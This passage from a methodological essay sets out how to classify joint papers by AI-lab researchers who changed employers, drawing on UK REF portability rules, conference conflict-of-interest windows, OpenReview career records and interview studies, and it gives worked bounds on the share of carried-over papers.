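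An analyst tracking the movement of knowledge needs both the work rule and the current-employer rule. Someone who worked on Codex at OpenAI and is now at Anthropic has taken knowledge from OpenAI to Anthropic, and the order of the two employers shows that direction. The current-employer rule alone can't show where the knowledge came from.

The byline rule is right for studying what readers see, such as how often OpenAI and Google appear together. The look-back rule shows how many of those links don't depend on recent colleagues, and it is useful for choosing which papers to examine first.

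### How the UK credits papers by staff who move

British universities have argued over these rules for years because the rules affect their funding. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment of university research, helps distribute around £2 billion a year, according to the overview of its latest guidance, REF 2029 (2025).

The 2014 assessment used a current-employer rule, counting a paper for whichever university employed its author on a census date. In *Credit for research outputs should go to the originating institution* (2017), Sweeney, then research director at England's higher education funding body, defended a proposal to leave the credit with the university the author had left. Sweeney explained that under the existing rule a university could support someone for many years and lose all credit if they left the day before the census. The proposal's supporters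 argued that this rule discouraged long-term investment in staff and drove up salaries. Most of those consulted opposed the change. Some pointed out that it is hard to establish where a piece of work originated, and others expected researchers to delay publication until after a move.

The REF 2021 rules were a compromise. An author's new university could submit a paper regardless of where the author had worked when writing it. The old university could also submit it if it had first become public while the author was still employed there. Otherwise, the old university had no claim through that author, even if all the work had been done there. Wonkhe's *Everything you need to know about REF 2029* leaves out this exception when it summarises the rules as letting both universities claim a mover's output.

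The next assessment, REF 2029, comes closer to a work rule. The January 2026 version of its guidance on outputs (2025) requires a "substantive link" between the university and the research. A university can show this link if it employed an author when the paper became public, or during the research in the two years before that. For books and other long projects, the limit is five years. The job must have lasted at least 12 months and been at least a fifth of full time. REF 2029 lists the contents of the final guidance of November 2026, which keeps sections on the link and the time limit.

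Ito's single-author paper shows how much these changes matter. Suppose Labs A and B are British universities, and Ito spends more than a year at each. She finishes the research at Lab A in June 2023, moves in July and publishes in May 2024. The table shows which universities could submit the paper, depending on whether she posted a preprint before leaving.

| Rules | No preprint | Preprint in June 2023 |
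|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lab B | Lab B |
| 2021 | Lab B | Lab A and Lab B |
| 2029 | Lab A and Lab B | Lab A |

The 2029 rules still let Lab B claim a paper it did nothing to support, because Ito was working there when it came out. By the same test, Anthropic could claim the Codex paper. This seems inconsistent with the aim of rewarding institutions that supported the research, which Piotrowski, the REF's head of policy, describes in *Navigating the complex landscape of portability for REF 2029*. Piotrowski also acknowledges concerns that early-career researchers will find it harder to get jobs if they can't bring credit for their papers with them.

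AI companies have no such funding at stake, but two of the system's flags would be useful in a dataset of their papers. Under the 2029 guidance, universities should flag an output if its author has since left, and also if the link to the university ended before publication. With both flags, an analyst could identify papers by people who had moved without reconstructing every career. The 12-month minimum would be less useful because it would exclude Schulman's stay at Anthropic.

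### How long a former employer counts

Funders and conferences also have to decide when a shared employer stops mattering, because they don't want people to review the work of friends. According to Indiana University (2025), the US National Science Foundation asks senior researchers on a grant proposal to list their affiliations from the past 12 months and their co-authors and other collaborators from the past 48 months. The longer period makes sense if writing a paper together creates a closer tie than working for the same institution.

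The main machine-learning conferences use a three-year window. NeurIPS applies it to past employers and to co-authors of research papers, as does ICML, another large conference, for its 2026 meeting. MLSys, a conference on the computer systems behind machine learning, counts employment within the last three years.

"The Attacker Moves Second" keeps seven cross-lab pairs under a three-year window counted back from the conference. Under a one-year window it keeps between 14 and 20, because Carlini had left Google more than a year before the conference, and the exact number depends on when Nasr left. For "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", a ten-year window that treated universities as employers might remove the only pair, since Carlini and Schulman both studied at Berkeley.

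Conferences can be cautious because wrongly excluding one reviewer does little harm when there are many others, but an analyst with 40 cross-lab papers can't discard evidence so freely. Three years is a reasonable default because conferences already use it and authors record their jobs with it in mind, though nobody seems to have tested whether former colleagues' projects usually end by then. Reporting the results for one, three and ten years would be sensible.

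### OpenReview as a source of job dates

OpenReview's career histories have start and end dates for each job, according to *Fields*, a page of the site's documentation, so a program can check two authors' histories for an overlap. This is an advantage over databases that infer jobs from bylines.

Researchers already use these histories. In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) studied where language researchers publish. He took their roles from OpenReview when it listed them and otherwise inferred them from affiliations. He also used the links in people's profiles to other databases to match records for the same person, which would help with researchers whose papers are listed under two identities.

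The histories may still have gaps. *Entering Institutional Data*, another documentation page, explains that a user needs only one position to save a profile. Each position must have a start date, but users leave the end date blank for a current job. If someone leaves OpenAI and forgets to add an end date, the profile will show them as still working there, possibly alongside a new job at Anthropic.

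Internships are a particular problem because conferences give different instructions for the same profile. NeurIPS asks for every affiliation, but ICML tells authors to generally record internships as personal conflicts instead of adding the company to their career history. An intern like Christiano could follow ICML's advice and leave no public sign of having worked at OpenAI.

ORCID, a registry that gives researchers permanent identifiers, has a similar weakness. *The academic wanderer* describes ORCID career histories as usually accurate but often missing or incomplete, because researchers fill them in voluntarily. OpenReview career histories are likely to be more complete for recent years, since conferences can reject papers over outdated profiles. But people who have never submitted to such a conference, probably including many engineers at AI companies, may have no profile. Any date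 that decides how to class a paper should therefore be checked against a personal page, a company announcement or a news report.

### Publications, CVs and interviews together

Dates alone can't show why two people wrote a paper together. In *Studying co-authorship network dynamics throughout geographical trajectories of researchers*, Bernela and Milard (2016) listed the 660 publications of two senior chemists at the same laboratory in Toulouse, whom they called Sophie and Arnaud. They then used the chemists' CVs to establish where each had worked and interviewed both about how they had met their co-authors.

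Sophie had spent almost her whole career in Toulouse, while Arnaud had worked in Italy, the United States and France. From the publications alone, Bernela and Milard could map where Arnaud's co-authors were. Adding his CV showed that 9.5% of his co-author links, counting each co-author once per paper, were with people at places where he used to work. Another 46.2% were with people at the place where he worked at the time. The 9.5% includes new projects with old colleagues, so it isn't the share of papers left over from his earlier jobs.

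The interviews revealed connections that neither papers nor CVs would show. Sophie met many of her closer co-authors through other people, and about half of all her co-authors were people she barely knew, such as students in a partner's team. Arnaud was formally employed in Dijon in 2003 and 2004 but spent those years on secondment in Toulouse, where he started collaborations that continued after he joined the laboratory permanently. Anyone who dated those collaborations from a list of his employers would put their start too late.

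Bernela and Milard studied only two chemists, chosen for the contrast between their careers, so we can't tell from their study how common any of this is. Their method would still suit AI papers, because there are few cross-lab papers. The interviews took about eight hours per person, or roughly a minute and a half per paper. An analyst with 40 papers could ask an author of each when the project began, who proposed it and whether both employers had agreed to it. Confidentiality would be a bigger obstacle than time, and some authors would have forgotten the dates or have reasons to play down a competitor's role.

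### Classing a paper

An analyst could combine these sources as follows.

1. Date the work. Look for early drafts, changes to public code, the dates of data collection, and notes about where authors did the research. Record the earliest and latest dates on which the work could have begun.
2. Date each author's jobs, again as ranges. Amodei, for example, was still at Google on 21 June 2016 and had joined OpenAI by about 16 August.
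3. Look for evidence that both employers agreed to the joint work, such as announcements by each company or a shared private model. One company's publicity for its own paper isn't enough.
4. Put the paper in one of four classes.

A paper counts as arranged cooperation if both employers agreed to or announced joint work, even if the authors used to be colleagues. If there is no sign of this, it counts as a carried-over paper when its authors began it under a shared employer, and as a renewed personal tie when former colleagues began it after the move. Any other paper is undetermined.

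The date ranges often settle the choice between a carried-over paper and a renewed tie. Suppose the work began between $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the author moved between $m_1$ and $m_2$. Then

$$s_2 < m_1 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{begun before the move}, \qquad s_1 > m_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{begun after it}.$$

If the ranges overlap, the analyst can't tell whether the project is new. A project by Amodei and a former Google colleague would be new if they started it in September 2016, but undetermined if they started it in July.

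Under this procedure, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and "Activation Atlas" count as arranged cooperation, and the Codex paper counts as carried over. "The Attacker Moves Second" is undetermined until someone establishes when the work began. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" is also undetermined. Carlini and Schulman had never worked for the same company, so it is neither carried over nor a renewed tie between colleagues, but we don't know whether their employers had arranged anything. The analyst should record which classes the evidence has ruled out, because this affects the totals.

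### Reporting a range

Suppose an analyst classes 40 cross-lab papers and finds 18 carried-over papers, 4 renewed personal ties, 6 cases of arranged cooperation and 12 undetermined papers. (These numbers are invented.) If any of the 12 could be carried over, the share of carried-over papers is at least

$$\frac{18}{40} = 45\% \qquad \text{and at most} \qquad \frac{18+12}{40} = 75\%.$$

The same reasoning puts arranged cooperation between 15% and 45%. The two shares can't both be at their upper limit, because each undetermined paper belongs to only one class. If a carried-over origin were ruled out for 3 of the 12 undetermined papers, as it is for "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", the upper limit for carried-over papers would fall to 67.5%.

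Without the undetermined papers, the share is 18 out of 28, or 64%. This figure is right only if the undetermined papers resemble the others, and they probably don't. Companies tend to announce cooperation they have arranged, which makes those papers easier to class, while a leftover paper with no note about a move may have nothing to identify it. The 64% could therefore be too low. It could also be too high, because companies can cooperate without announcing it.

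The range from 45% to 75% covers only uncertainty about these 40 papers. If they were a random sample from a much larger set, sampling error would widen it to roughly 31–86%. Finding the starting dates for a few more of the 40 would narrow the range for them, but only a larger sample would reduce the sampling error.

### When former colleagues start something new

A shared past doesn't prove that a paper is left over from an old job, which is a fair objection to the look-back rule. Former colleagues may begin a new project with both employers' approval. If 3 of the 6 arranged projects in the invented set also involved former colleagues, the look-back rule, with a long enough window, would flag $18 + 4 + 3 = 25$ of the 28 papers with a known history, and 7 of those 25 would not be leftovers.

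The four-way procedure avoids this error because it classifies papers by when the work began and what the employers did. A shared past employer is a reason to look for a starting date, but it is not enough on its own to classify a paper as carried-over. If the evidence is missing, the paper stays undetermined, even if it seems likely to come from a leftover project.

Approval is harder to interpret. An employer may approve a paper because it wants to work with the other company, or because refusing would annoy a valued researcher. Approval to publish is therefore weaker evidence of cooperation than approval to begin the project. The strongest evidence of the three is a contribution the researchers couldn't have made by themselves, such as access to an unreleased model.

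Some renewed personal ties may also be arrangements that neither company made public, so the 4 papers in that class are better described as having no known arrangement. An analyst who takes this possibility seriously should add them to the upper limit for arranged cooperation, raising it from 45% to 55%. The limits for carried-over papers would not change, because work on those 4 papers began after their authors had stopped sharing an employer.
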